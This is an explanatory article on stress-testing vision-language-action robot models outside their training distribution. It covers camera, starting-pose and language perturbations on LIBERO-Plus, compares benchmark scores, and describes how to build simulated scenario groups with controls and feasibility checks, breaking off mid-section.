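# Out-of-distribution stress tests for vision-language-action models: camera viewpoint, tool shape and human approach paths

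## What is a vision-language-action model, and when is a test outside its training distribution?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". It turns the instruction, the current images and the robot's joint readings into motion commands. The name dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented robot motions as text tokens so that a network built to answer questions about pictures could also move an arm. Researchers mostly test VLA models in simulators, where many now complete more than 95% of their test episodes. In a stress test, researchers change one condition of the scene, such as the position of the camera, and count how many of those episodes the model still completes. Interpreting that count requires knowing how the model produces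 its motions and which scenes its training data contained.

### From pictures to motion

Roboticists call any rule that turns what a robot observes into its next actions a policy, and a VLA model is one kind of policy. In their survey of the field, Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

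Here $I_t$ denotes the camera images at time $t$. One usually comes from a fixed third-person camera that views the robot and table from outside, and a second often comes from a wrist camera that moves with the robot's hand. The instruction is $\ell_t$, and $q_t$ is the robot's state, such as its joint angles and whether the gripper is open. The output $A_t$ is an action chunk, which consists of $H$ commands that the model predicts together.

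*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model, and times it on the soup can instruction. The model receives a third-person image and a wrist image, each 224 pixels square. An image encoder converts each image into 256 vectors, one per patch, and a small separate network converts the robot's state into one more vector. These vectors join the words of the instruction in a single sequence, and one pass through the model produces eight commands. Each command has seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one to work the gripper. The pass takes about 0.11 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

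The robot's low-level controller then translates the commands into joint movements, as *VoxelSBFL* (2026) describes. The arm executes all eight, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again. Early chunks bring the hand to the can. A later one closes the gripper, several more lift the can and carry it across, and the last one releases it over the basket. In the evaluation in *rMuscle* (2026), a paper on making this loop more efficient, a task typically took between 4 and 40 passes through the model.

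No separate software in this loop calculates the can's position in centimetres. Whatever the network has learned about position is encoded somewhere between the pixels and the seven numbers, which will matter once the camera moves.

The model also takes in no new observations while a chunk runs. If the can rolls away after the second command, the other six run anyway. Engineers accept this because chunks reduce the build-up of small errors, and Kim and colleagues got faster and more successful episodes by executing each chunk in full. But the later commands in a chunk may no longer fit the scene, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that the number of commands executed before the next observation is normally a constant picked by hand. Most VLA models also use only the current observation, according to Kadam and Parsa, and a single still picture shows the position of a person's arm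 but not its speed.

### What the training does and does not pin down

Developers start building a VLA model from a vision-language model, a network that captions pictures and answers questions about them, because both take the same inputs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), they hope the VLA model will inherit what the vision-language model learned from billions of web images with text. In open models, this core typically has two to seven billion parameters. Many teams then continue training on robot data. OpenVLA, the base model for OpenVLA-OFT, trained on about a million episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of recordings from 22 types of robot.

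The model is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on demonstrations for one particular robot or set of tasks. These are usually recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. There are far fewer of them than in the earlier training, and Kim and colleagues used 500 or fewer for each group of ten tasks. Results depend heavily on the fine-tuning recipe. OpenVLA's average success rate across four such groups was 76.5% with the original recipe and 95.3% with Kim and colleagues' revised recipe, using the same single camera. Adding the wrist image and the robot's state raised it to 97.1%.

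Both stages of robot training normally rest on imitation, also called behaviour cloning. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the standard objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)\right]$$

The loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took after the observations up to that moment, $o_{\le t}$. (OpenVLA-OFT uses a simpler variant that penalises the distance between the predicted action and the demonstrator's.) The loss is averaged only over the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}$. The network will still output seven numbers for an observation unlike any in $\mathcal{D}$, but no term in the loss depended on how good those numbers were.

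A policy can reach such observations even when a tester changes nothing. If the hand ends up a centimetre to the left of where any demonstrator held it, the next prediction is slightly worse and moves the hand further from the demonstrated positions. This error keeps growing over the episode.

A policy can still work outside its training distribution, because neural networks often behave sensibly between their training examples and somewhat beyond them. Kim and colleagues saw both good and bad responses to mistakes on a real two-armed robot. RDT-1B, a model from another group, sometimes misplaced a bowl and then poured the ingredients where the bowl should have been. They suspect it relied more on joint readings than on images. Another model, π0, failed to grasp a green pepper and tried again. Both models had learned from demonstrations, and nobody could have predicted from the training objective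 alone which would recover, so testing is necessary.

### LIBERO, and what a score of 97% covers

Most of the headline scores come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks in four suites, all for a single Franka arm at a table or kitchen counter. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tasks for a different purpose, to test whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can reuse old knowledge without losing it.

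- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and the instruction picks one by its location.
- LIBERO-Object changes the item that the robot has to pick up.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their arrangement and changes what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-100 mixes all of this. Its ten longest tasks form LIBERO-Long, which is the part that VLA papers usually report next to the other three suites.

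Each task comes with 50 demonstrations by human operators. A typical VLA paper fine-tunes on the demonstrations for a suite and then tests on the same ten tasks. For OpenVLA-OFT that meant 50 test episodes per task. (Kim and colleagues also tested several saved versions of each model and reported the best, so their figures probably lean a little high.)

The test scenes differ very little from the demonstrated ones. The third-person camera stays in the same place, and the objects' starting positions barely change. In the scene file that Liu and colleagues print for the task "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the bowl and the plate each start at a fixed rotation somewhere inside their own 5 cm square, and the cabinet starts inside a 2 cm square. A policy could do well on these tests by repeating one motion with small corrections.

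Some policies seem to do roughly that. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a modified version of the benchmark, attributes scores above 90% largely to "rote memorization of fixed mappings from the training set". According to Kadam and Parsa's summary, π0 scores above 90% on the standard scenes but 0% once the objects move slightly from their training positions. A policy that found the object in the image and moved to it would be unlikely to fail every time. However, π0.5, a later model from the same company, still scored 38% on one suite, so "memorization" describes some models better than others. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that moving the camera lowers performance by a comparable amount.

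A second reason for caution is that high LIBERO scores no longer separate models with robot pretraining from models without it. SimVLA reaches 98.6% with no robot pretraining, and VLA-0 and VLA-Adapter, which also lack it, score near the ceiling. Pretraining did help OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 5.2 points when Kim and colleagues left it out. But if 500 demonstrations per suite are enough for 98%, the score carries almost no information about what a million further episodes added, and one would hope a policy could draw on that wider experience when the scene changes. A score of 97% is good evidence that a policy can repeat its trained tasks under its trained conditions, but not of much else.

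### Out of distribution, but relative to what?

A test condition is out of distribution when it falls outside the range covered by the policy's training data, so the classification depends on the training set. For a policy trained on the LIBERO demonstrations, a bowl 2 cm from the centre of its square is in distribution, while a bowl 10 cm from the centre is out of distribution.

The camera has a single pose in those demonstrations, so a shift of even one millimetre counts as out of distribution, although nobody would expect it to lower the model's performance. Because the label doesn't show how difficult a test is, a useful report of a camera test also gives the size of the shift.

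The same scene can also be within one policy's training distribution and outside another's. A camera view 30 degrees to the left of the LIBERO position is new to a policy trained only on LIBERO demonstrations, but it may be familiar to a policy whose demonstrators kept moving the camera between recordings. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) marks the DROID dataset as covering changes of viewpoint and the Bridge V2 dataset as not covering them. If the first policy fails with the moved camera and the second succeeds, that may reflect only the difference in their training data.

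Fine-tuned models complicate this because they have at least two training sets. A camera pose that is missing from the 500 fine-tuning demonstrations may well occur somewhere in a million pretraining episodes, and often nobody outside the developer can check. Kadam and Parsa reviewed 43 works on manipulation and found that only 16 gave a single count of robot episodes. Others reported hours, or a phrase like "tens of thousands of hours", which doesn't show where the cameras were placed.

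Gao and colleagues faced the same difficulty, so they define each test as a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to a base task, whatever the pretraining data may have held. This is a sensible workaround, but while any altered scene counts as perturbed, calling it out of distribution requires naming a training set. For most current models, outsiders can inspect only the fine-tuning set. A reader can therefore verify that a scene is outside the LIBERO fine-tuning demonstrations, but usually not that the model has never seen it.

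### Does the right motion change?

Gao and colleagues sort perturbations, or changes in test conditions, into three overlapping types. A perturbation is visual if the initial images change, semantic if the instruction changes, and behavioural if an imagined expert who always completes the task would now act differently. Lighting and camera viewpoint are both purely visual, while a new object shape is visual and behavioural. For stress tests, it is useful to split the visual group further, because dim light and a moved camera pose very different problems for a policy.

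Dimming the lights over the soup can changes the colours in the image but not the can's position. The hand should make the same movement as before, so the policy only has to ignore the colour change.

If the lights are restored and the camera is moved instead, the correct movement is again the same, because the commands describe motions of the robot's hand and neither the robot nor the can has moved. But the relation between pixels and places has changed. Suppose the camera hangs one metre above the table, points straight down and has a focal length of 200 pixels. A point $x$ metres to the side of the camera's axis then appears $200x$ pixels from the centre of the image, so sliding the camera 10 cm sideways shifts the can by 20 pixels. A policy that still applies the old relation will send the hand 10 cm wide, which is more than the width of the can. This toy policy is cruder than a real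 one. The robot's hand is often in the image too, and a policy that steered by the gap between hand and can would be much less affected. Experiments are needed to find out whether real VLA models do this.

A tool of unfamiliar shape makes the demonstrated movement wrong because it changes the tool tip offset, which is the position of the tool's working end relative to the hand. If a spatula is 5 cm longer than the one in the demonstrations, the hand has to stop 5 cm further back. A policy that saw the scene perfectly but repeated the demonstrated movement would push the blade into the pan. The tester also has to show that the robot can do the task with the new tool. After a change of lighting or camera, the old movement still solves the task, so the tester only has to check that the cameras still have the relevant objects in view if the policy uses images.

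Whether a person reaching across the table changes the correct action, as a new tool does, depends on how the test defines success. LIBERO ends an episode when its goal conditions hold, in this case when the soup can is in the basket. A robot that knocks the person's arm aside and delivers the soup has therefore succeeded, and the correct action stays the same unless the arm physically blocks the way. If the scoring also counts contact with the person as a failure, the correct action changes, because the old path to the basket runs through their arm.

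## Which changes in conditions lower success the most?

Moving the camera and changing the robot's starting pose lower success more than any other change that researchers have tested across many models. Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that Fei and colleagues released in October 2025 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They took the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four usual suites and generated 14,000 altered versions, 2,000 for each of seven kinds of change:

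- Camera: the third-person camera moves or turns.
- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin the episode away from their usual angles.
- Sensor noise: blur, fog or distortion degrades the images.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object starts somewhere else.
- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Background: the walls, floor or tabletop get new textures.

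Fei and colleagues ran ten models on these scenes. The table gives success rates (%) for six of them, and the last row gives the average drop, in percentage points, across all ten.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Language | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
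| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Average drop, ten models | | 62.1 | 60.1 | 39.8 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 23.1 |

The average drops in success from changing the camera and changing the starting pose are too close to rank. Success fell more with camera changes for five of the ten models and more with starting-pose changes for the other five. At least four of the five models that were more sensitive to camera changes had no wrist camera to fall back on. OpenVLA and its descendants make up half of the ten models, so they weigh heavily in the averages.

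The layout score combines two changes: adding extra objects and moving the target object. When Fei and colleagues separated them, extra objects barely affected π0, π0-FAST and three other models, but moving the target lowered success sharply. So three of the most damaging changes (camera, starting pose and target position) are geometric, in that each changes the relation between what the policy observes and where the hand has to go. New textures don't change that relation, and they lowered success the least. Sensor noise doesn't fit the pattern, since it lowered success by 40 points without moving anything, perhaps because heavy blur makes the objects hard to locate.

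### The starting pose

π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when Fei and colleagues changed the robot's starting joint angles, its worst result across the seven kinds of change. They changed the angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians, which would be about 6 to 29 degrees. The camera and the objects stayed where they were. Unlike a camera shift, this change alters the correct action, because an expert would take a slightly different route to the soup can.

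A policy may fail here mainly because the demonstrations contain few approaches from such poses, which gave the network little to imitate. It might also rely on the joint readings more than on the images, as Kim and colleagues suspected of RDT-1B, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the original OpenVLA receives no joint readings and still fell to 4.1%.

Fei and colleagues found a similar pattern after further training. They fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 new recordings with varied cameras, lighting, textures, instructions, image noise and extra objects, but no new starting poses. Its total score across the seven kinds of change rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, but its score on new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

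### Why rewritten instructions seemed to matter so little

Language changes caused the second-smallest drop in success, although some of the rewrites were severe, such as one that called a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT still completed 81.5% of the episodes with rewritten instructions, which might suggest that it understands paraphrases. Fei and colleagues ran two more tests to check this.

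Deleting the instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object. Across the four suites, the only significant drop reported was on LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the design of LIBERO-Goal, where a policy needs the instruction to tell which of the ten tasks to perform. Another test changed the object named in LIBERO-Object instructions, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero because the models usually still picked up the original object, as in one episode where the robot fetched the soup when asked for butter.

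The small drop is therefore weak evidence of language understanding, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. The model had probably learned to recognise the task from the arrangement of groceries, and rewording an instruction does little harm if the policy barely uses it.

π0 lost 33 points and OpenVLA lost 50 when their instructions changed, so Fei and colleagues' claim that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is too strong. Other evidence is mixed. According to Watts and Cui's summary in *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026), nonsensical instructions left success intact in the LIBERO-PRO tests. However, *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences lowered the success of all four policies it tested on LIBERO.

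Watts and Cui looked for cases where a policy does react to wording. They tested π0.5, fine-tuned on the usual LIBERO suites, on instructions that differed by a single edit, with 50 episodes per phrase. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of episodes with "switch on the stove" and in 2% with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 56 percentage points. In another comparison, "fire up the stove" succeeded every time, while the more ordinary "turn on the stove" succeeded in 6% of episodes.

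Watts and Cui found these extreme cases by searching for them, using a language model that proposed pairs after seeing the scores of many different phrases. They tested 426 pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 would look significant by chance. A gap of 98 points over 50 episodes each is certainly not due to chance, but some of the smaller gaps may be. On tasks from the fine-tuning set, 44% of pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other LIBERO tasks, which is roughly what chance would produce. Watts and Cui interpret this to mean that π0.5 attends to language where fine-tuning taught it to, and that it has memorised particular phrasings there.

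Ordinary rewording is often harmless to π0.5. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) reworded object names in 13 tasks, and the model's average success stayed within five percentage points of the original. However, a single word can easily cause a severe drop in success on one task without changing such an average much.

How the instructions are reworded also matters. When Watts and Cui used deliberately convoluted instructions, π0.5's success on ten fine-tuned tasks fell from 97% to 47%. This 50-point drop would put language close behind the camera and the starting pose in the ranking above. Language ranks low in LIBERO-Plus partly because of the rewrites Fei and colleagues chose.

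### The ranking with 2026 models

After their first round of tests, Fei and colleagues removed the altered tasks that all or most of their models could solve, which left 10,030. Later papers report scores on this slightly harder set, where OpenVLA-OFT gets 56.4% under camera changes, compared with 59.7% on the original set.

Many of the newer models are world action models, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. They take the same kinds of input as a VLA model, so the same tests apply. *LeanWAM* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent collection of scores and lists fifteen models that were not among the original ten. The following are the average success rates (%) for each group.

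| Kind of change | Ten original models | Fifteen newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pose | 26.6 | 62.3 |
| Camera | 26.1 | 64.4 |
| Noise | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| Layout | 58.5 | 79.8 |
| Background | 71.6 | 83.1 |
| Language | 62.8 | 83.3 |
| Light | 67.1 | 94.5 |

The newer models do far better under every condition tested, but changes to the starting pose and camera still lower success the most, by a wide margin. Changes in lighting now have little effect.

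The models differ considerably in which changes lower their success the most, and also in their training data. Developers trained all the models in the next table on LIBERO demonstrations, and the second column shows what robot data they used before that. "None" means no large robot dataset, although the training data for the general image and video networks inside these models may have included footage of robots.

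| Model | Earlier robot data | Camera | Starting pose | Noise | Layout | Light | Language | Background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | about a million episodes | 56.4 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| π0.5, higher report | large datasets | 78.4 | 73.6 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 80.8 | 94.1 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, lower report | large datasets | 43.2 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 79.4 | 92.8 | 71.1 | 86.2 | 65.8 |
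| Cosmos Policy | none | 75.8 | 63.3 | 92.7 | 82.2 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 88.9 | 82.2 |
| LeanWAM | none | 90.9 | 61.8 | 97.1 | 79.8 | 96.4 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 84.6 |
| ResWAM | none | 52.3 | 71.0 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 89.9 | 98.3 | 81.1 |
| ΔWAM | 100 hours of video | 60.9 | 96.2 | 96.4 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 91.2 | 94.1 | 87.8 |

*ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports the best total, 87.8%, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5. During training, its method gives extra weight to the parts of a predicted video that respond to the robot's actions. The resulting policy handles new starting poses better than any other model in the table. Under camera changes it reaches only 60.9%, 14.9 points behind Cosmos Policy, the best model on camera changes in the paper's comparison. It does slightly worse still when the layout changes.

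The total reported in *ΔWAM* is doubtful. The paper defines it as all successes divided by all episodes, but weighting its seven scores by LIBERO-Plus's task counts gives 82.8%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for π0.5 and LeanWAM to within a tenth of a point. At 82.8%, ΔWAM would rank below π0.5.

ΔWAM's training data is also not entirely clear. Its developers trained it first on 100 hours of robot video without action labels, and then on "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's recordings or the varied set that Fei and colleagues made for LIBERO-Plus. The low camera score suggests LIBERO's, because the varied set includes thousands of recordings from moved cameras. If they used the varied set, calling the test out of distribution would be much harder to justify.

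The two rows for π0.5 show a larger problem with such comparisons. Li and colleagues list it at 84.4%, whereas Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResWAM*, list it at 65.8%. Fan and colleagues state that every policy in their comparison was trained on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Li and colleagues took their baseline scores from other papers and public reports and don't specify the fine-tuning data for each one. The scores for Cosmos Policy also differ, at 82.2% in one paper and 71.5% in the other.

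Even π0's collapse under camera changes now looks less certain. *ΔWAM*'s comparison, which cites *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes both the familiar camera score of 13.8% and a score of 61.0% from a rerun. On new starting poses, the rerun scored 40.8% instead of 6.0%. Since two runs of nominally the same model can differ by 47 points, a two-point lead in the total score means very little. The ranking of changes is more consistent than the ranking of models, though not perfectly so. In the π0.5 report with lower scores, camera is still the worst condition, but noise comes just below the starting pose.

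Pretraining on robot data probably explains some of the progress on starting poses. Li and colleagues note that the five best models on that condition in their table all had it. It isn't strictly necessary, since ResWAM reaches 71.0% without any. *Flex-π* (2026) gives a more direct comparison for the total score. Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA model that normally pretrains on about 38,100 hours of data, gets 78.3% when its developers leave that stage out. This is 10.3 points below Flex-π, which uses one seventy-sixth as much pretraining data as Qwen-RobotManip normally does. *OpenWAM* (2026) concludes that VLA models generalise better than world action models outside the training distribution, but that enough varied pretraining can make up the difference.

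Success on the unchanged tasks poorly predicts success under changed conditions. *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a model that shares its pretrained video network with an earlier model, Fast-WAM, and performs about as well on standard LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the test conditions, the newer model scores 78.3% and Fast-WAM scores 51.5%.

### What the rankings leave out

A benchmark can rank only the changes it tests. THE COLOSSEUM, a 2024 benchmark by Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, was an early attempt to automate such tests. According to Fei and colleagues, it varied the layout, background, lighting and camera, but not the instruction, the image noise or the robot's starting pose. It therefore could not show that a new starting pose lowers success as much as moving the camera does. LIBERO-PRO varies the objects, their initial states, the instruction and the environment, but has no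 separate camera test.

Adding more scenes doesn't solve this. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, lists 20 tasks in THE COLOSSEUM, 40 in LIBERO-PRO, 600 in LIBERO-X and 10,030 in LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus tasks are altered versions of the same 40 tasks, and each alteration belongs to one of the seven kinds.

★-Gen, a taxonomy by Gao and colleagues, groups changes as visual, semantic or behavioural rather than by which part of the simulator was edited, which makes some gaps easier to see. Of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, four are purely visual (camera, light, background and noise) and one is semantic (language). Only a new starting pose and a moved target call for different behaviour. But the taxonomy can't be used to predict how much a change lowers success, because the purely visual group includes both the most harmful kind in the original tests, the camera,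 and the least harmful, the background.

The order also depends on the size of each change. Camera rotations, joint angles and patches of fog have no common unit, and if Fei and colleagues had moved the camera less, camera changes could have ranked in the middle of their table. They grade their tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models solved each task, not by any physical measure.

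The seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus do not include tool shape or approaching people. The layout tests move the target object or surround it with others, but they never change the target itself. No tool changes length or curvature, and no person or hand enters the scene. The total score is an average weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, with 1,599 for the camera and 1,076 for the background. Since no tasks involve an unfamiliar tool or a person reaching across the table, a policy could score 100% and still fail with both.

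## How is a group of test scenarios built in a simulator?

To find out how a policy handles a longer spatula or a reaching arm, a tester has to build scenes that contain one. It helps to build them as a scenario group, which is a set of scenes that share a task and differ in one chosen factor, together with their controls. The general procedure is:

1. Choose a base task that the policy already solves.
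2. Choose one factor to change, such as the camera's position.
3. Set its levels in physical units, such as 10, 20 and 30 degrees around the table.
4. Freeze everything else, including the random seeds.
5. Run a feasibility check to show that the changed scenes still have a solution.
6. Add a control with no change at all.
7. Add a control that changes only the appearance of the scene.
8. Confirm that the levels lie outside the policy's training data.

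Published benchmarks tend to skip some of these steps, which affects what their scores mean.

### The base task and the unchanged control

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested seven early VLA models on 1,000 random scenes for each of four tasks. On average, the models succeeded in about 13% of scenes when picking up an object and in 0.5% when putting one object inside another. A drop from 0.5% would be too small to notice, so the lighting and camera tests used only the 1,434 runs in which a model had succeeded, and repeated each scene three times with the change. The models succeeded again in 61% of the repeats with altered light and in 34% of those with a moved camera.

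These figures probably overstate the damage, because some of the original successes were lucky. A model that solves a scene half the time will fail about half of the repeats even when nothing has changed. The right baseline is the model's success rate when the same scenes are repeated unchanged.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes unchanged scenes as a control in a benchmark that adds hazards such as obstacles and human hands to LIBERO-style scenes. On one set of tasks with obstacles on the table, π0.5 succeeded 58.0% of the time both in unchanged scenes and when the images were noisy. Without the control, a reader might have blamed the noise for all the failures.

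The same experiment shows why testers have to check the training data. The fine-tuning demonstrations had already varied the camera, textures, lighting, layout and the arm's starting pose, so most of these tests were probably not out of distribution. That may be why π0.5 still had a 60.7% success rate when the camera moved, while success rates collapsed in LIBERO-Plus. To test out-of-distribution performance, Cui and colleagues keep other scenes out of the fine-tuning data, including ones with unfamiliar obstacles and hand positions.

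### Changing one thing at a time

A single edit can change more than the tester intended. LIBERO-Safety's setting for surface materials randomises friction as well as texture, so if a cup slides away from the gripper, the cause may be the new friction rather than the unfamiliar texture. An edit can also make the instruction wrong. If the robot is told to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and the tester moves the bowl away from the box, the instruction no longer describes that bowl. Fei and colleagues therefore moved target objects only in ways that kept such relations true.

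A new tool or person changes how the scene looks as well as its geometry, so the tester needs a control that changes only the appearance. For example, a spatula that is 5 cm longer also looks unfamiliar. The tester can add scenes in which the original spatula has the new one's colour and material. If success falls just as far in those scenes, the extra length probably wasn't the cause. For a reaching person, the control could be an arm that is in view but stays well clear of the robot's path. When the change is purely visual, the tester can edit the images after the simulator renders them, as Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, so that the physical scene stays the same.

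Removing an obstacle can also help test whether a policy has only memorised detours, since such a policy would keep making them after the obstacle is gone. When Cui and colleagues cleared the table, π0.5 took a direct path to the target in the example they show, although its demonstrations were full of detours.

Saving the objects' positions keeps the rest of the scene fixed more reliably than reusing a random seed. If the simulator draws a random position for each object in turn, an extra object uses up some of those draws, so every object placed after it lands somewhere new even with the same seed. Cui and colleagues start all their test episodes from pre-recorded states, and they store 500 starting poses for the robot, which a scene file selects by number.

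π0 and π0.5 generate each action chunk from random noise, so two runs of the same scene can still differ. A tester can fix the noise, but the same noise may have a different effect once the images change, so each scene still needs several runs.

### Showing that a solution exists

When a robot fails in a changed scene, the task may be impossible there. The most convincing check uses a motion planner that receives the exact position of everything in the scene instead of camera images. In LIBERO-Safety, a person first marks a few key hand poses relative to the object, such as those for grasping and releasing it. The CuRobo planner then computes a path through those poses that avoids every obstacle.

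In scenes where unfamiliar hands held objects in the robot's way, the planner CuRobo succeeded 87% of the time and never collided. π0.5 succeeded 51.3% of the time, so most of its failures can't be due to impossible scenes. The 13% of scenes where CuRobo failed may or may not be possible, because a planner can also fail for other reasons, such as a badly marked pose. The simplest fix is to drop those scenes from the group.

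If a change doesn't alter the correct motion, replaying a successful demonstration takes less work. When Fei and colleagues added extra objects to their training scenes, they replayed existing recordings and kept the ones that still succeeded. Replay doesn't work for a longer spatula, because the old motion is no longer correct.

Wang and colleagues used rules to exclude impossible scenes. They listed impossible combinations by hand, such as an apple inside a Coke can, and kept objects at least 15 cm apart. These rules catch the obvious cases, but the results don't show how many of the scenes that involved stacking or inserting objects a robot could have solved, because no model succeeded in more than 3% of them.

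A planner also can't show that the images contain enough information, because it doesn't use them. For their lighting tests, Wang and colleagues confirmed by eye that people could still recognise the scene at 20 times the normal brightness and at one twentieth of it.

### Writing the scene down

LIBERO stores each task as a text file in the Behavior Domain Definition Language (BDDL), which comes from *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of simulated household activities. The file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. Each fact uses a predicate, a true-or-false statement about one or two objects, such as On(bowl, plate). The file doesn't prescribe actions, so any motion that makes the end facts true counts as a success.

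Cui and colleagues extended BDDL so that a file can also describe safety rules, moving objects and cameras. They call the result the Unified Behavior Domain Definition Language (UBDDL). A task in UBDDL has four parts:

- the goal conditions
- the safety constraints, which the simulator checks at every time step
- the starting distributions, which cover the poses of the robot and the objects, as well as the paths of anything that moves by itself
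- the environment parameters, which cover the camera extrinsics (the camera's position and orientation), the visual variations and the image noise

The following sketch is modelled on the sample file in their paper, with distances in metres, times in seconds and angles in degrees:

```
(:objects     soup_can_1 basket_1 cup_with_hand_1)
(:init        (On soup_can_1 table_left)
              (On basket_1 table_right))
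(:goal        (And (In soup_can_1 basket_1)))

(:constraint  (And (CheckRobotContact cup_with_hand_1)))

(:dynamics    (cup_with_hand_1
                (:motion_type linear)
                (:motion_direction 0 1 0)
                (:motion_travel_dist 0.30)
                (:motion_period 4.0)
                (:z_offset 0.20)))

(:robot_init_state 255)
(:cam_view    (:vertical 0) (:horizon 0) (:scale_factor 1.0))
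(:noise       (:gaussian 0) (:fog 0))
```

The robot has to put the soup can in the basket while a hand holding a cup moves back and forth along a 30 cm line. The episode fails if any part of the robot touches the hand or the cup. To build a scenario group, the tester copies the scenario file and edits one value. For example, changing `:horizon` from 0 to 30 moves the camera 30 degrees around the table, and changing `:motion_direction` moves the hand along a different line.

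The tester also has to decide what happens after a violation. LIBERO-Safety ends the episode at once, so the test doesn't show whether the robot would have completed the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) instead lets each episode run under the original benchmark's rules and scores safety afterwards from the recorded motion. This keeps the success rates comparable with published ones.

### What makes a level difficult?

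The most direct way to set difficulty is by the physical size or position of the change. SafeLIBERO, a benchmark introduced in *VLSA* (2025), has two levels for each of its 16 tasks. The obstacle is close to the target object in one and directly in the robot's path in the other. Anyone can verify these levels without running a model, but equal physical changes don't necessarily add equal difficulty. Moving the camera from 10 to 20 degrees may have no effect on a policy, while moving it another 10 degrees makes the policy fail.

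LIBERO-Plus grades each scene by how many of four models fail on it. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA on every scene. Level 1 contains the scenes that all four solved, level 2 those that three solved, and so on up to level 5, which contains those that none solved. Scenes with changed camera angles and scenes with patches of fog are therefore rated on the same difficulty scale.

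However, it ties the scale to four models from 2024 and 2025. π0 and UniVLA solved only 16% and 4% of the camera scenes, so at least roughly four fifths of those scenes must be at level 3 or above, however small the shift. With four newer models, many of the same scenes would move down the scale. The levels are also of little use for assessing the reference models, whose success at level 5 is zero by definition. And level 5 may include impossible scenes, because the filtering that Fei and colleagues describe removes scenes that were too easy but not scenes without a solution.

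Each of LIBERO-Safety's three levels has its own five tasks, so moving up a level changes the task as well as the hazard. In the grasping tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 50.0% of the time at the lowest level and 79.3% at the next one, which is supposed to be harder. It is better to define a scenario group's levels in physical terms and report the failures of particular models as results.

### Sampling and searching

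Once the range of a factor is fixed, the tester picks scenes from it. A grid covers every chosen level equally often and shows how success varies with the size of the change. But grids grow quickly, and five levels for each of six factors make 15,625 combinations. Random sampling scales better. In VLATest, 100 random scenes per task placed the target object in about 64% of the table's regions, and 1,000 scenes reached all of them.

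The alternative is to search for scenes in which the policy fails. If $f(s)$ is the probability of failure in scene $s$, sampling and search aim at different quantities:

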